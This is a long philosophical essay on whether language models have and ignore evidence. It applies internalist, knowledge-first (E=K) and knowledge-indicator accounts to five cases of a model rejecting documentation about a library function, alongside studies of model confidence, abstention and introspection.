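This is close to Case E, with two differences. These probes classify an answer as right or wrong, whereas the probe in Case E reads off the answer itself, "keeps blank rows". This matters little when there are only two possible answers, because a probe that marks "drops" as wrong also indicates "keeps". More importantly, the researchers used the probe's information to choose an answer, and the experiment does not show that the model itself could have used it.

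### Information that guides the answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use information about their own confidence. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B a thousand factual questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence in its choice from the probabilities it gave the options, adjusted to match how often it was right. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

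The models abstained more often when their earlier confidence had been low. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was around 77%.

For the causal test, they took 25 questions on which Gemma had been confident and 25 on which it hadn't, all answered correctly, and computed the average difference in its internal activity between the two sets. Adding this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Without either change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The largest addition reduced this to 7.0%, and the largest subtraction raised it to 66.5%.

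These numbers make the result look clearer than it is, because Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the fifth option, which was to abstain. The difference they extracted may therefore include a tendency to pick the fifth option, and adding or removing that tendency would unsurprisingly change how often the model picked that option.

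A later experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) partly avoids this problem. Kumaran derived the pattern from Gemma 4's activity just after it had answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. Adjusting that pattern still changed whether the model later stood by its answer. So at least one kind of information about an answer guides what a model does with that answer.

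In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They told models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and abstaining would score zero. If a model's confidence in its answer is c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so the model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 10, this threshold is about 0.91.

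They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered almost every question, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. The reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 stated an average confidence of 0.76. At that confidence and a penalty of 10, an answer has an expected score of 0.76 − 2.4 = −1.64, so abstaining is clearly better. But for penalties of 10 or more, only 12% of the model's decisions to answer or abstain were the right ones given its stated confidence. The highest figure among the ten models was 62%. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

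The two results are compatible. In another version of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. A model may act on its confidence when the prompt states the rule, but fail when it must work out the rule itself. The same could happen with documentation. A model that repeats "drops blank rows" might give the right answer if the programmer added "answer only from the page below". In that case, its earlier failure wouldn't show that it had lacked the information.

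Agolli thinks that an internal signal can be part of an agent's evidence even if the agent's self-assessment can't draw on it. Suppose a model has learned to check particular steps in its reasoning, and the check produces a state that represents whether they succeeded. If that state already guides whether the model revises its conclusion, there is reason to count it among the model's grounds. Excluding it only because the model's self-assessment can't draw on it requires an extra condition on possessing evidence. Accessibilists accept such a condition, and they need to argue for it.

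Confidence, as researchers have measured it, is probably not a signal of this kind. Agolli points out that the experiments test whether answers are correct, while higher-order evidence is about whether reasoning was sound, and a model can reach a true answer by bad reasoning. Gemma's internal activity just before its answer predicted even correctness only weakly, with a score of 0.59. A thermostat's reading is reliable without being evidence for the thermostat, and Agolli also denies that a model's signal becomes evidence merely because training has made it reliable.

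### Information available to self-assessment

The simplest way to find out what a model's self-assessment can draw on is to ask the model how confident it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts of how the model produces its reply. It may just report the probabilities with which it chose its words, or it may further evaluate how well its answer fits the question. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence correlated only weakly with confidence measured from probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4), and that each helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the other. This suggests that stated confidence is more than a readout of the probabilities, although the probabilities were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

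Kumaran's later experiment may explain why. Models answered a question and stated their confidence, then saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". He tested four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two sets of questions. The models rated their confidence on a scale of ten verbal labels, and these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of at most 0.65. The ratings were better at separating the answers a model would later stand by from those it would withdraw, with scores 0.05 to 0.26 higher in every comparison. Confidence measured from probabilities had no such advantage in most comparisons. He found the same pattern for stated confidence in four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

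So if the model in Case A reads the documentation and then reports that it is 95% sure of "drops blank rows", the report is a better guide to whether it will stick to this answer than to how strong its evidence is. An accessibilist shouldn't treat the report as a measure of the model's evidence.

Agolli also reports a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey planted representations of known concepts in models' internal activity and asked the models about their own states. Even the most capable models succeeded in only about 20% of trials under the most favourable conditions. In a 2025 study by Binder and colleagues, models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same behaviour, though only on simple tasks. That would be hard to explain if a model had no more access to itself than an outsider. None of these experiments included the flagship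 models of late 2026, which may do better.

Poor introspection counts less against the model in Case A than it may seem. To cite a newspaper, people need access to what it reported, but they don't need to know anything about their neurons. Likewise, the model can have access to the documentation even if it can't describe its own internal activity. A suitable test is to ask, "What are you relying on, and does anything in this conversation count against it?" If the model quotes the sentence about blank rows, it has the access that matters here, even if it would fail Lindsey's test.

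Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models lack reflective justification altogether. He borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from processes that reliably produce true beliefs, and reflective knowledge, which also requires a grasp of why those beliefs are well founded. Hila allows that models have something like animal knowledge. He thinks they reliably pass on information that people have already justified, but have no access to the reasons for what they have learned and can't evaluate evidence. In support, he points out that models still make things up.

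This is plausible for what a model has stored in its weights. If training left it with the claim "drops blank rows" but no trace of where that came from, it can't judge whether the source was reliable. It is much less plausible for a page in the context, which the model can quote, compare with other pages and check for a date. Hila's general claim that models can't evaluate evidence also needs more support than the fact that they make things up, since people sometimes do the same when asked for their reasons. The measurements favour the more modest claim that a model's judgments about its own answers are often better than chance but often worse than what a probe can recover.

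Hila's standard is also a high standard for knowledge. He accepts that people meet it for only a small part of what they believe, and that a commuter who trusts a bridge relies on engineers for the reasons it is safe. The commuter still has evidence that the bridge is safe, such as the fact that it has carried traffic for decades. So even if Hila is right that a model has no reflective knowledge about blank rows, the model could still have evidence about them.

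### Evidence that the model doesn't use

If models can ignore evidence, then what counts as a model's evidence has to depend on what information it could use in producing its answer, not on what it does use. Suppose one model gives the documentation too little weight and another gives it none. If evidence had to affect the answer, only the first model would have the documentation as evidence. The second couldn't be criticized for ignoring it, even though its failure is more complete.

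Perrine's examples show how hard it is to state such a condition for people. Ray, a prejudiced scholar, has good studies but isn't disposed to think of them. An evidentialist might respond that people possess whatever evidence they can bring to mind by reflecting on the question. Perrine replies with Hal, whose mental disabilities prevent him from following a line of thought. Hal knows that his sister lives in Nashville and remembers his visits when somebody asks, but he can't reflect on the matter on his own initiative. The proposal therefore requires too much, and the next one is that people possess whatever they could bring to mind if something directed their attention to the question.

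This suits language models, which usually start processing only when they receive a prompt. It also lets researchers test whether a model has a piece of evidence. They can go back to the point just before the model answered and ask about blank rows in several other ways. If the model mentions the sentence from the documentation, it already had that evidence. The follow-up questions must not contain the correction, or the model may be learning it from them.

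Perrine thinks that even this proposal fails. In Perrine's example, Emmett, an expert bird watcher, spots a goldfinch in mountains where goldfinches aren't known to live, then returns to his camp and falls asleep. He still knows that he saw a goldfinch, but his experience of it is over, and none of his other beliefs supports this one well enough. If somebody woke him, it might seem to him that he had seen a goldfinch. But being disposed to have a seeming isn't the same as having one, just as being disposed to yell isn't the same as making a sound. So Emmett appears to know something without having any evidence for it, even if everything stored in his mind counts as evidence he has. Perrine concludes that evidentialists have no plausible account of what it is to possess evidence.

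The objection is stronger against evidentialism, which requires evidence for every justified belief, than against the charge in Case A. That charge is about how a model responds while it is answering a question. The model is not asleep then, and whatever seemings or representations the question sets off are present. Emmett also differs from the model in that nothing competes with his belief.

But his example does raise the question of whether the model had any support for its old answer, since the weights may store "drops blank rows" without storing anything that supports it. In the earlier calculation, the claim that the function keeps blank rows had a probability of 0.3 on the model's other evidence, before the documentation arrived. An internalist has to say what that other evidence was. One option is that being asked about the function makes it seem to the model that the function drops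 blank rows, much as people often seem to remember a fact after forgetting where they learned it. If a functional state can count as a seeming, the old answer has some support. Otherwise, the documentation may be the model's only evidence, and keeping the old answer is even harder to defend.

Perrine also distinguishes bringing stored information to mind from acquiring new evidence, and holds that being able to acquire evidence doesn't amount to having it. This is useful for Cases C and D. A sentence already in the context is stored information in this sense, but the contents of a page the model has never opened are not.

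### When the documentation is wrong

Internalists can describe evidence as a mental state or as the claim that the state represents. McCain thinks the choice makes little difference, and Perrine finds that plausible for questions about possessing evidence. But the choice makes a large difference in Case B, where the documentation contains an error.

*Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* distinguishes classical from worldly internalism. Classical internalists identify a person's evidence with experiences and similar states, or with truths about those states. Worldly internalists also count claims about the person's surroundings as evidence. On their view, someone who has the experience of seeing a ripe tomato has the evidence that there is a ripe tomato, even if the tomato is made of wax.

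Worldly internalism has two attractions. Juan Comesaña and Matthew McGrath doubt that facts about a person's experiences can support beliefs about tomatoes, because those facts have the wrong subject matter. They also observe that people form beliefs about tomatoes by attending to the tomatoes, and hardly ever by considering their own experiences. Both points apply to Case A. The documentation is about a library function, and nothing suggests that a model must reason about its own activity before drawing a conclusion about blank rows.

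A problem arises if the evidence in Case B includes H, the false claim that the function keeps blank rows. The probability of H given H is 1, so a model with this evidence should be certain of H. But in the earlier calculation, the right probability was 0.79. To get this figure, the evidence has to be that the source asserted H. This evidence is true in both Case A and Case B, since the source asserted H in both.

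Inconsistent evidence causes another problem. *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* uses the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object in which each side seems to be closer than the next. If the evidence is everything that seems to be so, it contradicts itself. Models face a more ordinary version when a user pastes in two pages that disagree. Let the evidence e be that the function keeps blank rows and that it drops them. The usual definition of conditional probability is

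P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e),

and this is undefined because P(e) = 0. Defining conditional probability in some other way doesn't help, because a contradiction entails everything. Any hypothesis h, including that the programmer is the Pope, would then have probability 1 given e. It would also follow that any two contradictory sets of evidence support exactly the same conclusions, whatever they are about.

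This problem does not arise if the evidence is that one page states that the function keeps blank rows and the other states that it drops them. Both of these facts about the pages can be true, and how strongly they support either answer depends on how reliable the pages are.

Classical internalists can therefore avoid the false-evidence objection, which defeats only those internalists who add the page's claim itself to the model's evidence. If even "the page asserts H" might be false, for instance because software garbled the page on its way into the prompt, classical internalists can identify the evidence with the model's state of representing the page as asserting H. That state is neither true nor false. They still have to explain how it supports a conclusion about the function, but the calculation using the source's reliability suggests how.

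### The five cases

The most defensible internalism about models is functional. It counts a model's internal states as evidence when they represent what is in the context and the model could use them if directed to the question. Accessibilists add that the model must be able to cite these states when it assesses its answer. If Smithies is right, the model must also be conscious to have any evidence.

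In Case A, the model has evidence that its answer is wrong if it can produce the sentence about blank rows when asked about them. Most current models could do this with a short pasted page. Having the evidence doesn't settle whether the model responded badly.

In Case B, the model has the same evidence as in Case A, but the evidence is misleading. A model that disregards it gets the right answer, but has responded just as badly as the model in Case A. Internalists welcome this verdict because nothing available to the model distinguishes the two cases. Philosophers who think that evidence depends on the world will find the verdict much less attractive.

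In Case C, the model computes internal activity for every word in its prompt, so it contains the sentence even if the processing that led to the answer never drew on it. Whether it has the sentence as evidence depends on how it responds when researchers rewind the conversation and ask about blank rows in other ways. If it finds the sentence, it had the evidence and failed to use it. If no reasonable question leads it to the sentence, it did not have that evidence, just as Sara did not have her buried memory of the rain as evidence.

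In Case D, the correction is not part of the model's evidence, because no internal state represents it. The model may have evidence that it should check the documentation, such as a prompt that mentions the page and provides a tool for opening it. It can then be criticized for not checking, but it hasn't ignored what the page contains.

In Case E, a successful probe doesn't establish that the model has any evidence. If altering the information never changes what the model does under any prompt, only the researchers have evidence. If altering the information changes the row-counting script, mentalists can count the state as evidence, but accessibilists will still object if the model can't cite it. Even then, it may be wrong to say that the model ignored its evidence. A state that represents "keeps blank rows" and guides the model's code looks more like a belief than evidence for one, in which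 case the model's answer contradicts its own correct belief.

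## Evidence as what the model knows

Internalists credit the models in Cases A and B with the same evidence, although the documentation is correct in Case A and wrong in Case B. Timothy Williamson rejects their approach and holds that a subject's evidence is all and only what it knows (E=K). Nobody can know a falsehood, so in Case B the claim that the function keeps blank rows can't be anyone's evidence. In Case A it can be the model's evidence, but only if the model knows it.

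### The argument for E=K

For decades, philosophers tried to define knowledge as true belief plus something else, and critics kept finding counterexamples. Williamson (2002), in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, suggests that no such definition exists. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can define red as "coloured plus something else" without mentioning red. He therefore treats knowledge as basic and uses it to explain other things, including evidence. His argument for E=K has three premises: all evidence consists of propositions, a subject knows every proposition in its evidence, and everything it knows is evidence.

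Williamson argues that evidence consists of propositions. A proposition is something true or false that a "that" clause can express, for example that the function keeps blank rows. People use evidence to find the hypothesis that best explains it, to work out how probable a hypothesis is given it, and to reject hypotheses that are inconsistent with it. All of these uses require propositions. Nobody can explain Albania, only why Albania exists or has some feature, and a bloodied knife matters in court because the lawyers have rival explanations of how the blood got there. People also have to grasp a proposition to use it in these ways. So in Case A the page itself isn't strictly evidence. The evidence might be that the page contains a certain sentence, or that the function keeps blank rows, as long as the model can grasp these propositions.

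Williamson thinks evidence must be true because false evidence would be inconsistent with some truths and so rule them out. He imagines a convincing witness who lies, saying the accused was asleep at the time of the murder. The evidence then includes that the witness said this, but not that the accused was asleep. True evidence can still be misleading, as when somebody skilfully frames an innocent person, but truths never contradict one another. E=K therefore avoids a problem for some internalists, on whose views two conflicting pages leave the probability of every hypothesis undefined.

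To show that a justified true belief need not be evidence, Williamson describes someone watching a film of balls being drawn from a bag, with each ball put back before the next draw. Every ball so far has been red, so the viewer infers, justifiably and correctly, that the next one, which the film hasn't yet shown, was red too. The viewer's evidence rules out that the first ball was black, but it doesn't seem to rule out that the unseen ball was black. So the proposition that the unseen ball was red can't be part of that evidence, and Williamson explains this by saying that the viewer doesn't know it.

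He adds that evidence would otherwise multiply in a chain reaction. Suppose that justified true beliefs were evidence, and that a probability of 0.9 were enough to justify a belief. A model could infer a claim from its evidence, add that claim to its evidence, and repeat this twice more. The third claim might be only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 probable on the original evidence, but if all three claims were true, the model would have to treat each of them as certain.

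Hughes, in *Consistency and Evidence*, raises a problem for the case of the balls. If the viewer has seen enough red balls, they seem to know by ordinary induction that the next one was red. By E=K, this knowledge would be evidence, and would rule out a black ball after all. To avoid this, Williamson seems to have to be uncomfortably sceptical about induction.

Hughes's main objection changes the case so that the viewer does see the next ball. Somebody has secretly swapped the bag for one containing hundreds of black balls disguised as red and one that really is red. By luck, the real red ball comes out. The viewer doesn't know it is red, because a disguised ball would have looked the same. Yet it seems natural to say the viewer's evidence rules out a black ball. If so, a justified true belief can be evidence without being knowledge.

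This objection is less convincing for corrections. Suppose a folder contains hundreds of pages with undetectable errors and one correct page, and the programmer happens to paste in the correct one. It is hard to feel sure that the model's evidence now rules out that the function drops blank rows, because any page might be wrong, whereas a red ball in plain view seems to leave nothing to doubt. Since corrections usually reach models as testimony, someone could accept Hughes's verdict about the ball and still apply E=K to Case A.

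### How probable the correction is

According to E=K, the probability of a hypothesis h on a subject's evidence is P(h | E), where E is the conjunction of everything the subject knows.

Let H again be the claim that the function keeps blank rows. If all the model learns from the page is that the source asserted H, then P(H | E) ≈ 0.79, as in the earlier calculation. If it also comes to know H, then H is part of E, so "H and E" is equivalent to E, and

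P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

In a parallel example from Williamson, reputable books say that Henry V died in 1422. If a reader knows from them that he did, the reader's evidence includes the fact that he died in 1422. If a conspiracy has hidden that he really died in 1423, the reader's evidence includes only the fact that the authorities say he died in 1422.

A more reliable source doesn't by itself raise the probability of H to 1. Suppose the source would assert H with probability 0.999 if H were true and 0.001 if H were false. The assertion alone then makes H about 0.998 probable, and the probability reaches 1 only if the model knows H.

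Whether a model knows something depends partly on luck. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, someone whose belief is true merely by luck doesn't have knowledge. Many philosophers express this by requiring a belief to be safe, meaning roughly that it couldn't easily have been false.

For the documentation, safety depends on where the source's errors come from. If they are typos that could occur on any page, the page about blank rows could easily have been wrong, so the model knows only that the source asserted H. But suppose all the errors are on pages for an abandoned version of the library, and an editor checks every current page against the code. If the programmer pasted in a current page, it could not easily have been wrong, and a model that believes it may know H. The source's overall error rate could be the same in both situations,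 and the model may not know which one it is in.

Whether the model knows something also depends on how it forms the belief. If it accepts whatever users paste in, and they often paste in nonsense, it could easily have accepted something false. And if its other evidence made "drops blank rows" 0.7 probable, a single page might not be enough for it to know the opposite.

On Williamson's view, a proposition with probability 1 can still come into doubt later. In his example, someone puts one red ball and one black ball into a bag, and so knows that it contains a black ball. If the next ten thousand draws with replacement were all red, this person would no longer know that, because a mistake about the colours would now be too likely. So evidence can be lost. If the model knows H from the page but then gets good reason to think that the page describes a different library, it no longer knows H,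 and the probability of H can fall from 1 back to 0.3.

### Two identical runs

Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights and process the same prompt, including the documentation. In one run the documentation is correct and could not easily have been wrong. In the other it contains an error. Both copies accept the documentation and answer "keeps blank rows", unlike the models in Cases A and B. Their acceptance matters because a model can't know something it doesn't believe.

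Internalists hold that the two copies have the same evidence, on which H has a probability of about 0.79. On E=K, the copy with the correct page knows H, so H has probability 1 on its evidence. The copy with the incorrect page knows only that the source asserted H, so H's probability is about 0.79 on its evidence.

Internalists count this against E=K. The two copies go through the same computation, so training could never make the model treat the two pages differently. If evidence is supposed to guide belief, a difference in evidence seems useless to a model that can't respond to it. It also seems unfair to rate the second copy's belief as less well supported, since that copy did exactly what the first one did.

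Williamson replies that no theory makes evidence something a subject can always identify. He points out that it isn't obvious to him how many shades of blue he is experiencing, and that treating evidence as mental doesn't make it easier to recognize. This is even more plausible for language models, which rarely noticed the concepts that Lindsey had planted in their internal activity. But the reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a model's internal states affect what it does even if it can't identify them, while whether the page is true makes no difference to either run.

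Williamson gives a better answer in a later paper, *E = K, but what about R?*, which separates the evidence for a belief from the quality of the dispositions that produced it. He discusses a thinker who sees blood on a knife and another to whom a demon gives an indistinguishable experience when there is no bloodied knife. Both use the same good dispositions, which ordinarily give people knowledge through sight, but the demon's victim uses them in unfavourable circumstances. In the same way, the two copies of the model can be equally reasonable in how they read documentation, even if only one has H as evidence.

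The difference in evidence matters to Williamson because he wants evidence to tie belief to the world. A consistent and sufficiently blinkered Holocaust denier might do very well on a theory that identifies evidence with inner states, but most of the evidence that matters consists of publicly available historical facts. The difference also matters to the programmer, who wants to know what the function does and can learn it only from the copy with the correct page.

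The choice between the two views makes little difference to a developer deciding whether to retrain the model, since nothing in the runs gives a reason to change one copy and not the other. E=K also may not distinguish the models in Cases A and B. Both reject the correction, so neither knows H. If each knows that the source asserted H, and neither knew the right answer beforehand, they have the same relevant evidence.

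### Whether models know anything

If language models know nothing, then on E=K they have no evidence to ignore. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models. They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a 1 or 2.

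| Definition | A model knows a claim if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | the claim is true, and the model believes it and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | the claim is true, and the model believes it with a justification that researchers can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
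| Knowledge as basic | the model's "knowledge bank" includes the claim | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | the claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably has true beliefs about the claim and about the relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed |

A model can meet some of the definitions and fail others. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama 3 8B, a small model, it answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. They concluded that it fails the true-belief definition because its beliefs contradict one another. It meets the justified-true-belief definition because it gave a good explanation of why platypuses are mammals despite their unusual features, and it meets the predictive definition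 because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. But the contradiction may not be real, since people who say that mammals don't lay eggs often mean it as a generalization with exceptions. The true-belief definition would also leave people with almost no knowledge, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

The heavy vote against treating knowledge as basic does not necessarily count against E=K. Fierro and colleagues attribute that definition to Williamson, but their version doesn't require the claim to be true, and on its most extreme reading a model knows whatever it outputs. Williamson holds that people can know only truths, so someone can reject the idea of a knowledge bank and still accept his view.

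The survey also asked whether language models know anything now. Among philosophers, 11% said yes and 54% said no. Computer scientists were almost evenly split, at 34% yes and 31% no. When asked whether models could know anything in theory, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists said yes. These answers are from 2024 and concern the models of that time. They are also opinions, and the philosophers mostly reported understanding language models less well, while many of the computer scientists reported a weaker grasp of epistemology.

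Fierro and colleagues' proposed test for intellectual virtue is more useful for Case A. If a model seems to have learned something from reliable text in its prompt, researchers should check that its answer comes from that text, for example by tracing the internal processing behind it. A model that answers "keeps blank rows" because of the documentation could pass, whereas one that changes its answer after any objection would fail. The definition itself seems too strict, because it allows no motive besides truth. Developers also train chat models to be helpful and brief, and people who form beliefs partly to please their friends can still know things.

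*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that language models' outputs aren't knowledge, because no reflective control governs them, they don't hold firm under pressure, and nothing in the model is committed to them as claims that need defending. If this is right and E=K is true, "the model ignored its evidence" is false in all five cases.

A model that repeats its answer despite the documentation already strongly resists revision, so what it lacks must be something like a tendency to keep answers for good reasons and give them up for better ones. Some models may do this badly, but that would be a reason to test them on particular claims, not to assume in advance that they know nothing.

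The demand for reflection is a bigger obstacle, and Williamson has reason to reject it. He thinks animals need knowledge of their surroundings to survive and get it through perception. A dog can know where its bowl is without reflecting on its grounds for believing this or committing itself to defending them. If knowledge required reflection, E=K would deny evidence to dogs and small children too. A defender of the requirement could accept this. They could also say that evidence doesn't have to be knowledge, but then the argument would no longer show that models lack evidence.

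The plausible position in between is that models know some things, and that each claim that a model knows something must be checked separately. Williamson does not define knowledge, but it requires truth, belief and the absence of luck. If a chat model has beliefs, the contents of a short page in its prompt are among the easiest things for it to know, since it can quote the page accurately and its answers change when the page changes. It is harder for the model to know what the library function does, because the page must be right and the model must have accepted it.

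### Corrections that the model doesn't believe

E=K has an awkward consequence for the charge in Case A. The model rejects the correction, so it doesn't believe that the function keeps blank rows. Since knowledge requires belief, it doesn't know this either, and the correction isn't part of its evidence. A model that refuses to believe a correction therefore seems not to be ignoring evidence, however good the correction is. If the model had accepted a page that could hardly have been wrong, H would have had probability 1 on its evidence. Because it refused, that probability is at most 0.79.

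One reply is that the model still knows what the page contains. Its evidence then includes the fact that a fairly reliable source asserted H, which makes the probability of H about 0.79. A model whose credence in H stays at 0.3 is out of line with its evidence, even though H isn't part of that evidence. So the model can still be faulted, but for ignoring the fact that the source asserted H rather than for ignoring H itself.

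Thomas Kelly, whose objection Williamson discusses, doubts that this fallback is always available. A person who sees what looks like blood on a knife normally thinks there is blood on the knife, without forming any belief about appearances. A young child may not even have the concept of appearance. In the demon's version of the case, such a thinker seems to know nothing that supports the belief. Williamson once answered that people know many things without considering them, as people out walking usually know that they are walking. In the later paper he grants Kelly's point for the sake of argument and accepts that the thinker has no evidence for the belief.

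Reading differs from seeing in a way that helps E=K. To learn about a function from a page, a reader first has to take in what the page says, and the programmer may even have written "according to the documentation". The reader therefore already has the fallback evidence, which is that the page says so. A model could show that it grasps the difference between what a page says and what is true by accurately reporting an obviously false page while denying its content. If it can't tell them apart, it resembles a creature Williamson describes, which takes a drug, hallucinates food and has no concept of appearance. He allows that such a creature may have no perceptual evidence that there is food ahead.

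But the fallback doesn't help if the model skips the sentence. Williamson addresses this case with a norm that a good cognitive system must be open to acquiring knowledge. Otherwise the safest policy would be to believe nothing, and an animal that followed it would soon die. He notes that seeking knowledge is sometimes as easy as "just reading the page in front of you".

His example is a recruiter who reads the CVs of applicants of a preferred race and gender much more carefully than the others. The recruiter learns more in favour of the preferred applicants and votes for one of them. All the recruiter's beliefs could be knowledge, and the vote could fit the evidence, but the recruiter is at fault for how they gathered that evidence. A model that relies on its memory of a function and skims the documentation would be at fault in a similar way. Its own bad habits would leave it with too little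 evidence, which is different from having evidence and ignoring it.

But gathering knowledge takes time and effort, and nobody can look into everything. Williamson says that a secretary who has no part in the decision and leafs idly through the same CVs isn't negligent. Likewise, a model that skips a footnote in a thousand pages has a better excuse than one that skips the only sentence the programmer pasted in. Negligence depends partly on practical matters, such as how much is at stake and how long a search would take.

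A different reply changes the theory so that evidence includes whatever a subject is in a position to know. On Simion's account, which takes this approach, a correction can still be evidence even if the subject doesn't believe it. Williamson objects that a subject may be in a position to know each of several things but not all of them together. Suppose an agent has time to open only one of ten log files before it must answer. All ten together make it very probable that a disk failed, while any smaller number make it improbable. If the agent's evidence included every file it could have read, that evidence would strongly support a conclusion the agent had no way of reaching.

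This is a good reason not to count all ten files, but a weaker reason to exclude the correction in Case A, a single sentence that the model has already read and could believe along with everything else it knows. Still, the change doesn't always restore the correction to the model's evidence. If the source's errors are typing slips that could occur on any page, the model isn't in a position to know H, and its evidence is at best that the source asserted H.

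The argument also assumes that a model that repeats its old answer doesn't believe the correction. This may be false if belief is defined by the role of internal states, because a model's output may not match what it believes. A model told that a function keeps blank rows could believe this, write its code accordingly, and still output "drops blank rows". If that belief is knowledge, the correction is part of the model's evidence, and its answer contradicts that evidence.

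### What the model knows in each case

If models can have knowledge at all, E=K gives the following verdicts:

- Case A: The model probably knows that the source asserted the correction. That makes "keeps blank rows" about 0.79 probable, so repeating the old answer with undiminished confidence does ignore evidence. The correction itself isn't part of that evidence, because the model doesn't believe it.
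- Case B: If the model knows only what the source asserted, "keeps blank rows" is again about 0.79 probable, and the model goes against its evidence while getting the right answer. If it knew from training that the function drops blank rows, and still knows it after reading the page, then "keeps blank rows" has probability 0 and repeating the answer is correct. The figure of 0.3 in the earlier calculation assumes that the model had no such knowledge.
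- Case C: The model probably has no evidence from the sentence. It could perhaps find the sentence if somebody asked the right question, but people don't know what is in a book merely because they could look it up. Without the sentence, "drops blank rows" is still 0.7 probable, so the old answer fits the model's evidence. Any fault is in how the model reads long documents.
- Case D: The model doesn't know what is on a page it has never opened, so the old answer is again 0.7 probable on its evidence. If it knew that the documentation was one tool call away and that the question mattered, it was negligent not to look.
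- Case E: A probe can't establish knowledge on its own. But if the state it detects guides the model's code, and the model has it because of reliable training and not by luck, the model may know that the function keeps blank rows. Internalists hesitated here because such a state looks more like a belief than evidence for one. On E=K, a belief that is knowledge is also evidence, so "keeps blank rows" has probability 1 and the model's output contradicts what it knows.

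## Evidence as facts the model is in a position to know

On E=K, the model in Case A can keep the correction out of its evidence just by refusing to believe it. In *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, a chapter of *Resistance to Evidence*, Simion (2024) defends an account that avoids this result. It counts as evidence facts that a subject could easily know, whether or not the subject believes them. In a review, Saint-Croix calls this change in what it means to have evidence the book's centrepiece.

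### Knowledge indicators

According to Simion, a fact e is evidence for a subject S that p if and only if

1. S is in a position to know e, and
2. P(p | e) > P(p), where P is the probability on S's total evidence.

She calls such facts knowledge indicators, because raising the probability of a claim brings S closer to knowing it.

Taken literally, the second condition fails whenever e already belongs to S's total evidence, because e then has probability 1, P(p | e) equals P(p), and e doesn't raise the probability of p. The natural repair is to measure the increase against the rest of S's evidence. In Case A, e is the fact that the source asserted H, the claim that the function keeps blank rows. The probability of H is 0.3 on the model's other evidence and about 0.79 when e is added. So e is evidence for H as long as the model is in a position to know what the page contains. The model doesn't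 have to believe e or H.

These facts can be external to the subject or internal. If a table is in plain view, the person in front of it has as evidence both the fact that the table is there and the fact that they have a visual experience of a table. But a fact can be reliably correlated with the truth without being evidence. Simion imagines a person whose wishes for a table are strongly correlated with the presence of tables, though the person doesn't know this. The wish raises the objective probability that a table is there, but not the probability given that person's evidence.

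For the model, the pattern that the probe detects in Case E may be no better than this wish. Researchers know that the pattern tracks right answers because they trained the probe on answers they had already marked, so for them it is evidence about blank rows. The model has no such record. However, Simion doesn't require people to have a record of their own perceptions before those count as evidence. If the model has learned to rely on the pattern, its defenders can argue that the pattern is more like a perception than a wish.

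Since evidence consists of facts, H can't be evidence in Case B, where it is false. The account therefore faces the objection about identical runs of a model, one with a correct page and one with an incorrect page. Simion answers Jessica Brown's version of this objection, which compares an ordinary person with a brain in a vat that has the same experiences. The two seem equally justified, although only the person perceives real objects. Simion agrees that they are equally justified (if the brain entered its vat recently), because both use properly working capacities, but their evidence still differs. Two copies of a model that both accept their pages could likewise be equally justified without having the same evidence.

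Brown also objects that Simion's definition makes a known fact evidence for itself, since P(H | H) = 1. If the programmer asks why "the function keeps blank rows" is the right answer, it doesn't help to reply "because it keeps blank rows". Simion replies that her opponents have a similar problem, since they too will usually have to count known facts as part of a person's evidence. That is a fair point, but her opponents can still deny that a fact supports itself. For the charge in Case A, it is safer to cite the fact that the source asserted H, which is evidence for H on any of these views.

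### Evidence that a subject refuses

Simion arrives at her account through cases in which people resist evidence. In one, Anna, an expert on Glasgow's geography, tells George that the central station is to the right. George doesn't believe her because he thinks women aren't to be trusted. On E=K, the station's location is not part of his evidence, because he doesn't know it.

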